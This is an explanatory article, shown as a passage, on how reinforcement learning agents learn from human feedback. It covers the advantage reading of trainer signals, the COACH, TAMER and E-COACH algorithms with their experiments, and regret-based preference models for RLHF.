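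Because the advantage measures how much better a step is than the agent's usual behaviour, larger improvements earn more praise. For the random agent, stepping toward the goal has an advantage of +1 in cell 0, +3 in cell 1 and +5 in cell 2. MacGlashan and colleagues call this differential feedback, and argue that it can show which behaviours matter most and convey urgency.

Praise for a good action fades as the agent chooses it more often, because V moves closer to that action's Q and the advantage falls to 0. The table shows this for cell 1, assuming the agent has the same probability of stepping toward the goal in every cell.

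| Chance of stepping toward the goal | V in cell 1 | Advantage of "toward" | Advantage of "away" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | +3 | −3 |
| 75% | −3.70 | +0.78 | −2.33 |
| 90% | −2.48 | +0.23 | −2.11 |
| 100% | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Praise declines much faster than criticism. When the agent is right three times out of four, praise has fallen by about three quarters, while criticism of a wrong step has fallen by less than a quarter. MacGlashan and colleagues call this diminishing returns. It saves the trainer work, and there is no need to separate training from the period when the agent works on its own, because a satisfied trainer gives less feedback.

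**Praise, then criticism, for the same middling action.** The corridor has only two moves, so this strategy needs another example. Suppose an agent at a junction can take a route of 3, 6 or 10 steps to the goal and always completes the route it starts. If it has always taken the longest route, choosing the middle one has an advantage of −6 − (−10) = +4. If it has always taken the shortest, the same choice has an advantage of −6 − (−3) = −3. For an agent that takes the longest route with probability q and otherwise the shortest, the advantage is 7q − 3, so praise turns to criticism once q falls below about 0.43. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy shaping, and say it gives the learner a direction to follow at every stage. (Policy Shaping is also the name of an unrelated algorithm.)

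MacGlashan and colleagues, citing a textbook on behaviour modification, say that professional animal trainers learn all three strategies. Out of habit or training, a trainer could therefore give feedback that looks like an advantage without estimating any values.

### Why advantages can be added up

In the toll-road example, an agent could choose badly by adding up action values, because each value already includes later costs. Adding up advantages does not cause this error. If the trainer always compares the agent with the same earlier policy and there is no discounting, the advantages along a route sum to the route's return minus the value of its starting state. With the random agent as the standard, the advantages of the three steps from cell 0 to the goal are 1, 3 and 5. Their sum, 9, is the difference between the direct walk's return of −3 and the random agent's expected return of −12.

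The learner also gains nothing by going in loops. Stepping back from cell 2 to cell 1 and forward again earns −5 + 3 = −2, which is the penalty for two wasted steps. In any task where going around a loop earns nothing, the advantages along it cannot add up to more than zero.

People's ratings do not behave like advantages. Most of the 37 trainers in the experiment by Ho and colleagues gave the garden circuit a positive total, although the dog had just followed the path perfectly for two days. Measured against that perfect behaviour, the advantage of each correct step is 0 and that of each wrong step is negative, so the total could not be positive. The ratings may still have ranked the moves in the same order as advantages would.

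### How well the advantage fits the dog ratings

The junction example resembles the dog experiment because it also has a poor, a middling and a good route. The route lengths are invented, so only the signs matter in the comparison.

| Earlier behaviour | Advantage of choosing the middling route | Agreement with the best route | Mean rating from trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | Wrong | +9.8 |
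| Alright | Zero | Wrong | −18.3 |
| Good | Negative | Wrong | −10.8 |

Neither reading matches all three ratings. If trainers had checked the step only against the best route, all three groups would have criticized it. If they had reported advantages, the alright dog would have received a rating near zero for doing what it always did. Instead, its mean rating was clearly below zero and the lowest of the three, though not reliably different from the good dog's.

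One explanation is that trainers expect progress. By the third run, those with the alright dog had rated two slow runs and seen no change, so they may have compared the dog with how good they thought it should have become. Those with the good dog may have treated its detour as a single lapse. Alternatively, trainers may have used a fixed standard and relaxed it only when the dog had previously done much worse. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

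The definition of advantage also assumes that the agent takes one step and then returns to its usual policy. Suppose a bad dog moves left, then follows its old habit and walks back and through the green. The step wastes two moves, so at −1 per move its advantage is −2, even for a bad dog. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this problem in their derivation by assuming that the agent already behaves perfectly in every other state, but the bad dog had given its trainers no reason to expect that.

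Many trainers praised the step anyway, probably because they saw it as the beginning of the alright route. That makes the step a sign that the dog's policy has changed. The advantage formula can't account for such a sign because it holds the policy fixed when scoring the step.

### Fading praise and tired trainers

Researchers had already noticed that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues cite 2001 work by Isbell and others on Cobot, an agent in a text-based social world; a 2012 study by Knox and others called *How Humans Teach Agents*; and the dog experiments by Ho and others. They also point out an obvious alternative explanation, that trainers get tired.

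Fatigue is hard to rule out in the Cobot case, because its users came to the online world to talk to each other and may have lost interest in rewarding a program. Fatigue explains the Tetris trainers' behavior less well, because they stopped when they saw no room for improvement.

Ho and colleagues measured the decline most carefully. In the longer of their experiments with a pre-programmed dog, they fitted a trend to the ratings for correct steps along the path. Praise started at 0.89 on a scale from −1 to +1 and fell by about 0.05 per day. On the twelfth day, after seven perfect days, it was 0.43, about half the starting level. Feedback that matched the action's advantage would have been zero by then, or very close to it if the trainer still had doubts about the dog.

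The decline is in the direction the advantage reading predicts, but its size does not match. Other explanations would also account for a decline. Trainers who use praise to inform the learner have less reason to give it once the learner knows the route. Some trainers may have been deliberately weaning the dog off rewards, as Ho and colleagues suggest. Tired trainers might also leave the slider closer to its starting point.

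The dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues avoids the fatigue problem because all the trainers had watched two runs before the step being compared. Tiredness could have weakened their ratings, but it would not have made one group praise a step that another group criticized. This split between praise and criticism is therefore stronger evidence for policy dependence than any decline in the amount of feedback.

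A study of fading praise could also separate fatigue from the advantage explanation by letting the agent get worse again. A tired trainer would respond weakly to the new mistakes and to the recovery, whereas a trainer who compares the agent with its recent behaviour would criticize the mistakes sharply and start praising correct steps again. Ho and colleagues programmed a relapse on the thirteenth and last day of their longer experiment, but their analysis of praise covers only days 2 to 12. Even a relapse would not distinguish trainers who use the advantage from trainers who simply inform a learner that seems to have forgotten, since both would start praising correct steps again.

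### Can trainers tell how good the agent is?

A trainer who gives advantages as feedback has to know the agent's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues write that an exact advantage would require the trainer to "peer inside" the learner, and that in practice trainers estimate its policy by watching. The evidence suggests that trainers can judge the learner's overall ability this way. In the experiment with 37 trainers, Ho and colleagues asked people after each day how good the dog was, and the answers had an average correlation of 0.95 with the dog's programmed ability.

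Trainers were less accurate about improvement, which the same people rated after each day from the second onward. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true day-to-day change, and 0.49 in the longer experiment. In their 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues had reported 0.85 rather than 0.44 for the same participants. They suggest that people may need to see more of the learner's actions to judge improvement than to judge ability.

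This is a problem for the idea that trainers reward improvement. Trainers may not need to judge improvement over time, since they can compare a single step with what they think the dog usually does. But if the dog is learning quickly, their idea of what it usually does could be out of date, and they might keep praising a step that has already become routine. This lag would explain some of the leftover praise, though probably not after seven perfect days in a row.

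*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines how users judge whether their feedback has improved an agent's policy, which it says has been studied less than how agents learn from people. MacGlashan and colleagues had also proposed, as future work, studying how people model the agent's current policy and how that model differs from the actual policy.

### Dependence on the past is not a forecast

The dog experiment shows that feedback on a step can depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, but it does not show that trainers work out where the step will lead. A trainer could take earlier behaviour into account without looking ahead, and vice versa.

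| | Feedback stays the same whatever the agent usually does | Feedback depends on what the agent usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer works out consequences | Rates the step by its value under the best policy | Rates the step by its advantage |
| Trainer does not work out consequences | Checks the step against a known right answer | Checks whether the step looks better than last time |

The reversal in sign is evidence against the left-hand column, at least for this task, but it does not distinguish between the two rows on the right. The trainers knew the goal and had seen all three routes, so they could have praised the first step left because they knew it began a better route than the one through the green cells.

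Praise for the step involved a prediction in the sense that they had to expect the dog to continue along the route, because one step to the left achieves nothing by itself. But being able to predict the rest of a familiar route does not mean that they could work out where an unfamiliar one leads. An agent that relies on its trainer's foresight needs the trainer to judge steps whose consequences they have not already seen.

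To show that people forecast consequences, an experiment would have to change the consequences and keep the past the same. For example, half the trainers could see a new fence across the alright route, far from the start. For everyone, the dog would take the same first step to the left after the same two bad runs. Of those who see the fence, trainers who only recognize the route would still praise the step, while those who think ahead would not, because the dog is heading for a dead end. No trainer should see a run that reaches the fence before rating the step, since they could then answer from memory.

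The researchers could also vary how far the dog has to go back from the fence, just as the garden experiment proposed earlier would vary the harm done by the pit. This would test whether feedback is proportional to improvement, which the original experiment could not do because it compared only one step.

Experimenters could show a third group the usual route with no fence but tell them that the dog always goes back to its old habits after one step. Strict advantage feedback would then be negative, but trainers who wanted to encourage any attempt at a better route might still praise the dog. Their feedback would show whether trainers judge the single step or the policy change they think it signals.

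### What later work made of the result

Policy-dependent feedback became a standard category in the field. Zhang and colleagues use it in their 2021 survey to separate TAMER's model from the one behind COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on the advantage reading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 extension of COACH, assumes that feedback can serve as an estimate of the advantage. Neither work repeated the dog experiment. The finding depends on the ratings of one step in a small grid, and it would be much more secure if the experiment were repeated with more trainers and a larger task.

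In 2021, Shah and colleagues, including Michael Littman, a co-author of the dog study, assumed that a trainer may choose among several kinds of feedback and that a designer cannot know in advance which it will be. This is a weaker assumption than that trainers give advantages. They therefore analysed learning from immediate reward, from agreement with the trainer's policy and from advantages. They set immediate reward somewhat apart, citing behavioural evidence from Ho and colleagues that people do not typically give it. Their analysis is mathematical and involved no human trainers, so it does not show how common each kind is.

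Advise instead assumes a fixed rate of labelling errors and treats contradictory signals as mistakes, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes. Suppose a trainer praises the detour five times while the dog performs badly and criticizes it five times once the dog performs well. Advise would have equal numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels and would put the probability that the detour is a good action at 0.5. If the trainer was comparing the dog with its usual behaviour, all ten signals were consistent, and the agent has lost the information they carried about its progress. In the dog experiment, people's tendency to praise or criticize changed with the dog's earlier behaviour, which a fixed error rate cannot explain.

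Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards gradually, and Ji and Chen later described this in larger games. This pattern is harder to distinguish from policy dependence because the agent improves as time passes, so the trainer could be responding to the improvement or to the passage of time. The dog experiment is more informative because the groups differed in the dog's behaviour, not in how long they had been training.

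For an agent that learns only from the next signal, policy dependence is mostly harmless at any one moment, because advantages rank the actions in a state just as action values do. But the agent collects its signals at different times. If the trainer strongly praised the long route when the agent was a beginner, and later barely responds to the short one because the agent now takes it regularly, a model that stores both signals may rank the long route higher, because it compares advantages measured against different policies.

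## How COACH turns feedback into policy changes

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the advantage reading of feedback. The agent keeps no model of the trainer's signals. It uses each signal when it arrives and then discards it, so it doesn't mix up praise from different stages of its training. Praise raises the probability of the action it refers to, criticism lowers it, and a stronger signal moves the probability further.

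### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

COACH belongs to a family of methods called actor-critic algorithms. The actor is the policy, whose parameters θ set the probability of each action. The critic is a second component that estimates values and scores the actor's steps. Let ρ be the discounted return that the agent can expect from its starting states. A 1999 result by Sutton and others gives its gradient, the direction in which to change θ to raise ρ fastest:

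∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q^π(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The formula gives more weight to actions with high values, especially in states the agent often reaches.

Subtracting a baseline v(s) from Q changes nothing, as long as the baseline is the same for every action in the state:

Σ_a ∇π(s, a) v(s) = v(s) ∇ Σ_a π(s, a) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

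The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's effects cancel out across actions. If the baseline v is the state value V, subtracting it from the action value gives the advantage.

An agent takes only one action at a time, so it updates the policy for that action:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The agent takes likely actions more often and so updates them more often. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for this. The number f has to equal Q^π(s, a) − v(s) on average. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the critic computes f by comparing the outcome of a step with the outcome it predicted. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's signal as f.

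For the random agent in cell 1 of the corridor, the advantage is +3 for stepping toward the goal and −3 for stepping away. Suppose the policy has one preference number for each move, both starting at 0, and turns them into probabilities with softmax. If α is 0.1 and the agent steps toward the goal, a signal of +3 raises that move's preference by 0.15 and lowers the other by 0.15. The probability of stepping toward the goal rises from 50% to 57%. If the agent steps away instead, a signal of −3 has the same effect.

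A trainer who reported the action values, −7 and −13, would make learning more erratic. The probability of stepping toward the goal would fall to 33% after a correct step and rise to 79% after a wrong one. But the average change in the preference for "toward" would still be 0.15. If a generous trainer adds a constant to every signal, the constant's effects also cancel out on average, provided that each signal affects only one step.

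### Real-time COACH

A trainer can't comment on every decision of a robot that makes 30 a second, so Real-time COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues' practical version of the algorithm, spreads each feedback signal over recent steps. It uses an *eligibility trace*, a running total of the policy changes that would make the agent's recent actions more likely. At every step, the existing total is multiplied by a decay factor λ, so older actions count less.

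```
θ ← initial policy parameters
e_λ ← 0 for every decay rate λ in the set
repeat once per time step t:
    draw action a_t with the probabilities π(s_t, ·) and take it
    f ← sum of the trainer's signals since the last step
    λ* ← the decay rate that the trainer selects with the signal
    for each λ in the set:
        e_λ ← λ × e_λ + ∇π(s_(t−d), a_(t−d)) / π(s_(t−d), a_(t−d))
    θ ← θ + α × f × e_λ*
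```

The delay d accounts for the trainer's reaction time by keeping the most recent d steps out of the trace. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy does not change.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. Signals of +1 and −1 used a trace with λ = 0.95, and a signal of +4 used one with λ = 0.9999. The weights in a trace add up to 1 / (1 − λ), which equals 20 full steps (about 0.7 seconds) for the short trace and 10,000 steps (about 330 seconds) for the long one.

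The short trace mainly accounts for differences in reaction time. If the trainer responds half a second after an action, that action gets 63% as much credit as the newest step in the trace, which the trainer probably wasn't judging.

With the long trace, a trainer can wait to see how a sequence of actions turned out and then credit all of it, without having to predict where each step will lead. The long trace also makes the agent far-sighted, because each action gets credit for the later +4 signals, discounted by λ per step, just as a return discounts later rewards by γ.

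The long trace also lets positive feedback reinforce any earlier mistakes along with the good actions. A +4 at the end of a two-minute session gives the session's first step about 70% as much credit as the latest one, because the pseudocode never resets the trace.

### Three simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on an eight-by-five grid. The direct route to the goal ran through six forbidden cells, so the agent had to go around them. Simulated trainers gave one of three kinds of feedback. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times and reported the median number of steps to the goal.

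| Simulated trainer's signal | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell, 0 otherwise | Learns | Can fail to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable, but slower than Q-learning, at λ = 0.9 |
| Fixed judgement: +1 for the best move, +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell, 0 otherwise | Fails because of positive circuits | Learns, slightly better than COACH | Learns |
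| Advantage over the learner's current policy | Mostly fails; 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improve in 100 episodes | Best of the three |

COACH learned from all three kinds of feedback, although it needed an eligibility trace for the first. It also learned from a trainer who judged each action against a fixed correct action, so COACH's success with a trainer does not show that the trainer's feedback represents advantages.

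The comparison is less fair to TAMER than it looks. As printed in the paper, the simplified TAMER rule adds α × f to its estimate after every signal, so it keeps all the praise an action has earned. Knox and Stone's rule instead moves the estimate toward the signal, so old feedback fades. This difference particularly handicaps the simplified version when the feedback changes with the learner's policy.

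### Five behaviours on a robot

The TurtleBot had a camera and could move forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. Its policy depended on hand-built image features that recorded roughly where a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top were. The trainer couldn't see these features and gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller.

Three of the five behaviours needed only direct training. The robot learned to follow the ball, to approach it when it was far and back away when it was near, and to back away from it when it was near and turn away when it was far. The trainer built the other two from parts:

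- To make the robot alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, and then taught the same for the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth.
- To teach it to go to the cylinder, the trainer borrowed a method from animal training called lure training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. A single +4 then reinforced turning to face the cylinder, moving toward it and stopping there. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

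With COACH, the robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the trainer's time checking it. TAMER, with the same features and its typical settings, spread credit evenly over delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It learned the three direct behaviours but neither of the composed ones. Lure training failed because TAMER could not credit a long sequence with one signal.

The robot results are a demonstration. MacGlashan and colleagues call them qualitative, and the paper reports no statistics for them. The only trainer was a co-author of the paper, who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, such as giving less praise once a behaviour was established. The results show that COACH can learn these behaviours from an expert, but not how often it would succeed or how it would do with other trainers. The lure result is also evidence that hindsight is useful, because the trainer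 gave the +4 after the robot had arrived.

The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the preference for the chosen action directly, because it learns faster this way. With true advantages, the two versions have the same average effect. But unlike the original update, the variant does not protect against generous trainers. If a trainer adds a constant to every signal, the robot strengthens whichever action it already takes most often, even if it is the wrong one.

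### How a reward can weaken the behaviour it rewards

TAMER had trouble with alternating. After the trainer taught the cylinder half, the robot had lost some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course. In every behaviour, the trainer had to repeat feedback on earlier decisions after teaching new ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with a constructed example. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever the ball was in view and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. To teach it to stay, the trainer used many rapid presses, which added up to a strong signal. The trainer then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it moved forward.

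Suppose TAMER predicted a signal of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The agent stays, and the trainer presses +1 as praise. Because 1 is below the predicted 4, TAMER lowers its estimate for staying. With a step size of 0.4, the estimate falls to 4 + 0.4 × (1 − 4) = 2.8, and moving forward now has the higher prediction. COACH instead multiplies the +1 by the direction that makes staying more likely, so the same press can only strengthen staying.

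Knox and Stone's version of TAMER ignores silence, so in this example the trainer would have done less harm by not pressing at all. Many trainers gradually give weaker praise as the agent improves, so they risk triggering the problem. It occurs only if the estimate for the praised action falls below the estimate for another action. In the corridor, fading praise for the right step would do no harm as long as the estimate for the wrong step stayed negative.

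### What convergence requires

"Convergent" in COACH's name means that the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change improves it, though a better policy may exist. The guarantee assumes that the trainer's signal equals, on average, the action value under the agent's current policy minus a quantity that doesn't depend on the action. It therefore depends on the trainer updating their estimate of that policy as the agent learns.

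Shah and colleagues found that when trainers give other kinds of feedback, the original COACH can learn a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, an agent chooses between a route that gives a reward of 4 and then 10 and a route that gives 10 immediately. The first route is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it always prefers the first route. This matters only if the task has a discount factor, and a trainer who just wants the robot to reach the ball may not have one in mind.

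E-COACH (episodic COACH) is a modified version of COACH that starts a new trace in every episode, does not let it decay, and multiplies the signal at step t by γᵗ. It has a convergence proof for each of three kinds of feedback.

If the trainer reports immediate reward, the undecayed trace credits each action with all the signals that come after it. The discounted sum of these signals estimates the action's value. E-COACH therefore follows the same gradient as REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Like REINFORCE, it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but a nearby policy may be better.

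Shah and colleagues analyze policy feedback, which is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. They first prove that if every policy that maximizes this feedback is also best for the task, then an agent that nearly maximizes the feedback will do nearly as well as possible at the task. They then argue that the target policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + … and that any mistake removes a term from this sum.

This argument assumes that the signals never stop. In the corridor, reaching the goal ends the episode, so an agent in cell 2 receives only 1 for finishing. If it shuttles between cells 2 and 1 forever, it receives γ / (1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62 and equals 4.7 at γ = 0.9. E-COACH would then have the same incentive as the dog in the garden. The proof holds for continuing tasks, or if the agent keeps receiving 1 after reaching the goal.

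With advantage feedback, the later signals in the trace average 0 if the agent draws its actions from its current policy, so on average each action is credited only with its own advantage. This depends on the trainer comparing the agent with its current policy. If the trainer still compares it with an earlier, worse policy, the later signals have a positive average and the trace adds them to the action's credit.

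Shah and colleagues also considered TAMER and Q-learning, and ran E-COACH and both of these on the 10-by-10 grid with simulated feedback.

| Feedback | E-COACH | Original COACH | TAMER | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Proof of convergence | Converges, but can be suboptimal if γ is below 1 | Fails, because it ignores future reward | Known to converge to the best policy |
| Agreement with a target policy | Proof of convergence | Same weakness | Works if it explores enough | Converges to the target policy |
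| Advantage | Proof of convergence | Should converge, by MacGlashan and colleagues' argument | Not settled; struggled in the grid | Not settled; seemed to converge in the grid |

The results for Q-learning conflict with those from MacGlashan and colleagues' grid, where Q-learning failed when the feedback was a fixed judgement of each move. The two studies used different signals. The grid's episodes also ended at the goal, and positive circuits cause harm in tasks of that kind.

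E-COACH's discounting also weakens feedback given late in an episode. If an agent chooses an action every 33 milliseconds and γ is 0.99, a signal ten seconds into an episode has only about 5% of the effect of the same signal at the start. A trainer who corrected the end of a long task would see very little effect.

### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced Deep COACH, which learns from raw images with a neural network. The test environment was a Minecraft room of ten by ten cells with a gold block in the centre. In one task the agent had to reach the block, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room.

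The second task is hard to specify with an ordinary reward function. An agent rewarded at each corner and penalized for crossing the middle would learn to stand in one corner and collect the reward. A trainer can criticize the agent for stopping.

Learning from so few signals required several changes to COACH. Before training, the researchers taught part of the network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images that an agent had collected by acting at random. They then froze that part, so feedback trained only two small layers. The agent also stored windows of up to ten steps, each ending with a signal, and updated its policy on 16 windows at a time. One delay step covered just over a second, and the trace decayed quickly (λ = 0.35).

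The agent always took its most probable action, because trainers find it hard to judge a random mixture of moves. A further term in the update kept the action probabilities close to even, so a few signals could visibly change the agent's behaviour.

Two of the authors taught both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 signals. They compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER and the original COACH, which used a linear policy. In the first task, over five trials, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach the block consistently after a few episodes. The original COACH failed to generalize and sometimes got stuck repeating one action, no matter how much feedback it received.

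Only Deep COACH learned a regular patrol, in three runs of the second task. Deep TAMER circled the room but stopped often. It sometimes got stuck turning left and right because the credit for successive signals overlapped, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also sometimes forgot and cut through the middle of the room, but usually corrected itself after a few more updates.

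The trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, which the paper presents as a sign that feedback depends on the agent's current policy. But the trainers had designed the algorithm around that idea. Unlike ordinary trainers, they gave mostly criticism early in the first task. The paper leaves tests with non-experts to future work.

Storing signals also weakens the argument for treating them as advantages, because the trainer judged each action against the policy the agent had at the time. Deep COACH multiplies each stored step by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for how often the agent now takes the action, but it doesn't update the trainer's judgment. If the agent took an action 25% of the time when the trainer praised it and now takes it 75% of the time, the ratio triples the weight of the old praise, even though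 the action's advantage has shrunk.

### Successors up to 2026

In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) tested Deep COACH with some incorrect feedback. The trainer was a program that compared the agent's moves with an expert policy, and they randomly reversed up to 40% of its signals. In Cart Pole, a simulated pole-balancing task, Deep COACH still learned with unlimited feedback, though more slowly. This makes sense because reversing 40% of the signals leaves the average signal one fifth as strong but still in the right direction. With a limited number of signals, Deep COACH could fail.

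Their algorithm adds a classifier, trained first on a small set of correct signals, that predicts what the signal for each action should be. The algorithm keeps the signals that fit the classifier's predictions, reverses some of those that fit worst, and trains the policy on the resulting signals. In Cart Pole, a simulated moon landing and a grid where the agent must find a key and open a door, it learned when up to 40% of the feedback was wrong.

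However, the method assumes that each action in each state has only one correct signal. If a trainer's judgement of an action changes with the agent's behaviour, as in the virtual-dog experiment, the classifier could treat the new signals as errors and reverse them. This would discard the kind of feedback that COACH was designed to use.

Other researchers have moved away from COACH. Ji and Chen say that treating feedback as an advantage reduces the effects of inconsistent feedback, but they kept GUIDE's conversion of ratings to reward. Zhang and colleagues chose this conversion for GUIDE because a task's own reward is hard to combine with feedback that represents a value. They also criticize earlier studies for testing fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. Their own study was larger, but it included an improved Deep TAMER and not Deep COACH, so it does not show which use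 of feedback works better with ordinary people.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still classes TAMER as a replacement for the reward function and COACH as guidance that acts on the policy gradient. It extends the interpretation of feedback as an advantage beyond human trainers to any signal that measures a learner against its own current ability.

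Another algorithm is also called COACH, short for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". Its teacher indicates whether to increase or decrease a continuous action such as steering. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) extends D-COACH, a deep-learning version of this algorithm. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) mistakenly uses the "Corrective Advice" name for MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm.

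## When comparisons between behaviours carry the same foresight

TAMER and COACH both need a person who reacts while the agent is acting. The method that later became standard, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), only needs a person, here called a rater, to look at two short recordings of behaviour and pick the better one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent to collect that reward. Christiano and others popularized the method in 2017, and AI companies later used it to fine-tune ChatGPT and other language models.

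When a rater compares recordings, the program doesn't have to correct for reaction time or interpret silence, but it still has to make an assumption about what the rater's choice measures. The rater may be comparing how much reward the agent collected in each recording, or how well it acted.

### Two models of a choice

A recording shows a *segment* (σ), a run of states and actions. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with more summed reward, which the literature calls its partial return:

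P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic( Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂) )

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large difference into near certainty. The program searches for the reward function that makes the raters' choices most probable.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the segment with less *regret*, which measures how far the agent departed from the best behaviour:

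P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic( regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) )

regret(σ) = Σ [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

V\* and Q\* are the state and action values under the best policy, so the regret of a step is its advantage against that policy with the sign reversed. If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret(σ) = V\*(first state) − [ Σr(σ) + V\*(last state) ]

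Regret therefore combines the segment's summed reward with the values of its first and last states. The value of the last state accounts for the reward the agent could still earn after the segment ends.

Suppose a rater compares two segments that start in cell 1 of the corridor. In the first, the agent steps forward twice and reaches the goal. In the second, it steps back and then pushes against the end wall. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 3, so the regret model predicts that 95% of choices will favour the first segment.

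The two models can also rank a pair of segments in opposite orders. In an example from the 2022 paper, one car is speeding toward a brick wall, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, while the approach to the wall has not yet done so, so the summed-reward model ranks the car heading for the wall higher. It also favours buying a lottery ticket that happened to win, whereas the regret model scores the decision to buy it.

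Summed reward can also fail to determine the best policy in tasks that end. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the predicted choices between segments of equal length, because both totals change by the same amount. But changing the corridor's reward from −1 to +1 per step would make the best policy avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices generated by regret always determines which policies are best, while choices generated by summed reward sometimes don't.

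### What raters chose

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. In the instructions, each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick road, a coin earned $1, a roadblock cost $1, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed those who had not understood the task, 50 people and 1,812 choices remained.

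Because the researchers had taught everyone the reward function, they could compute summed reward and regret for every segment and see which predicted the choices better. They scored each model by the average negative log of the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. On a geometric average, the regret model gave the actual choice a probability of about 57%, against 54% for the summed-reward model. The regret model did better, but neither predicted individual choices well.

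In a more direct test of foresight, the researchers took pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward and checked whether people still preferred the segment that had improved the van's position more. People did, with correlations of at least 0.3, so they were responding to something beyond the reward they had seen the van collect.

A rater could favour the van that ended nearer the destination without forecasting what the rest of the trip would cost. Knox and colleagues designed the grid so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best driving was hard to work out, so raters probably did not calculate regret exactly. Because each move always had the same outcome, the experiment could not separate raters who judged decisions from raters who judged where the van ended up.

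The choice of model also affected what an agent learned. With small sets of choices, rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With large sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the summed-reward model did so only with the help of pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to improve its results. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than random driving.

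Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game again in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* to test whether raters could be steered toward either model.

| Change to the procedure | People in each group | Steered toward summed reward | Steered toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each segment's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Choices shifted | Choices shifted |
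| Teach people to compute it | 10 | Choices shifted | Choices shifted |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Choices shifted | No shift |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

In the last row, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people's answers toward summed reward, but asking which reflected better decision-making barely changed them, perhaps because people were already judging that. The third row also suggests that people judge decision-making without being asked to. In the new game, the regret model fitted untrained people's choices better than the summed-reward model fitted the choices of people trained in summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that computing regret in an unfamiliar game tired people out.

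Both studies used small groups, and they share several researchers and the same kind of grid. In both, raters without guidance tended to favour regret. The studies also show that wording can change what a choice measures, so an algorithm designer cannot assume that people always have this tendency.

### An advantage function used as a reward

Most RLHF systems assume that raters compare behaviours by summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what such a system learns if its raters choose by regret instead. The system looks for a number for each step such that the totals explain the raters' choices, and the numbers it finds are the steps' advantages under the optimal policy. It then passes these advantages to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if they were rewards.

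If the numbers are exact, this does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest possible total from any state is 0, whatever the discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore has the same best policies as one with γ = 0. It just does unnecessary computation, because picking the action with the highest number in the current state is already optimal.

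An exact advantage also can't make a loop worth repeating. With certain outcomes and no discounting,

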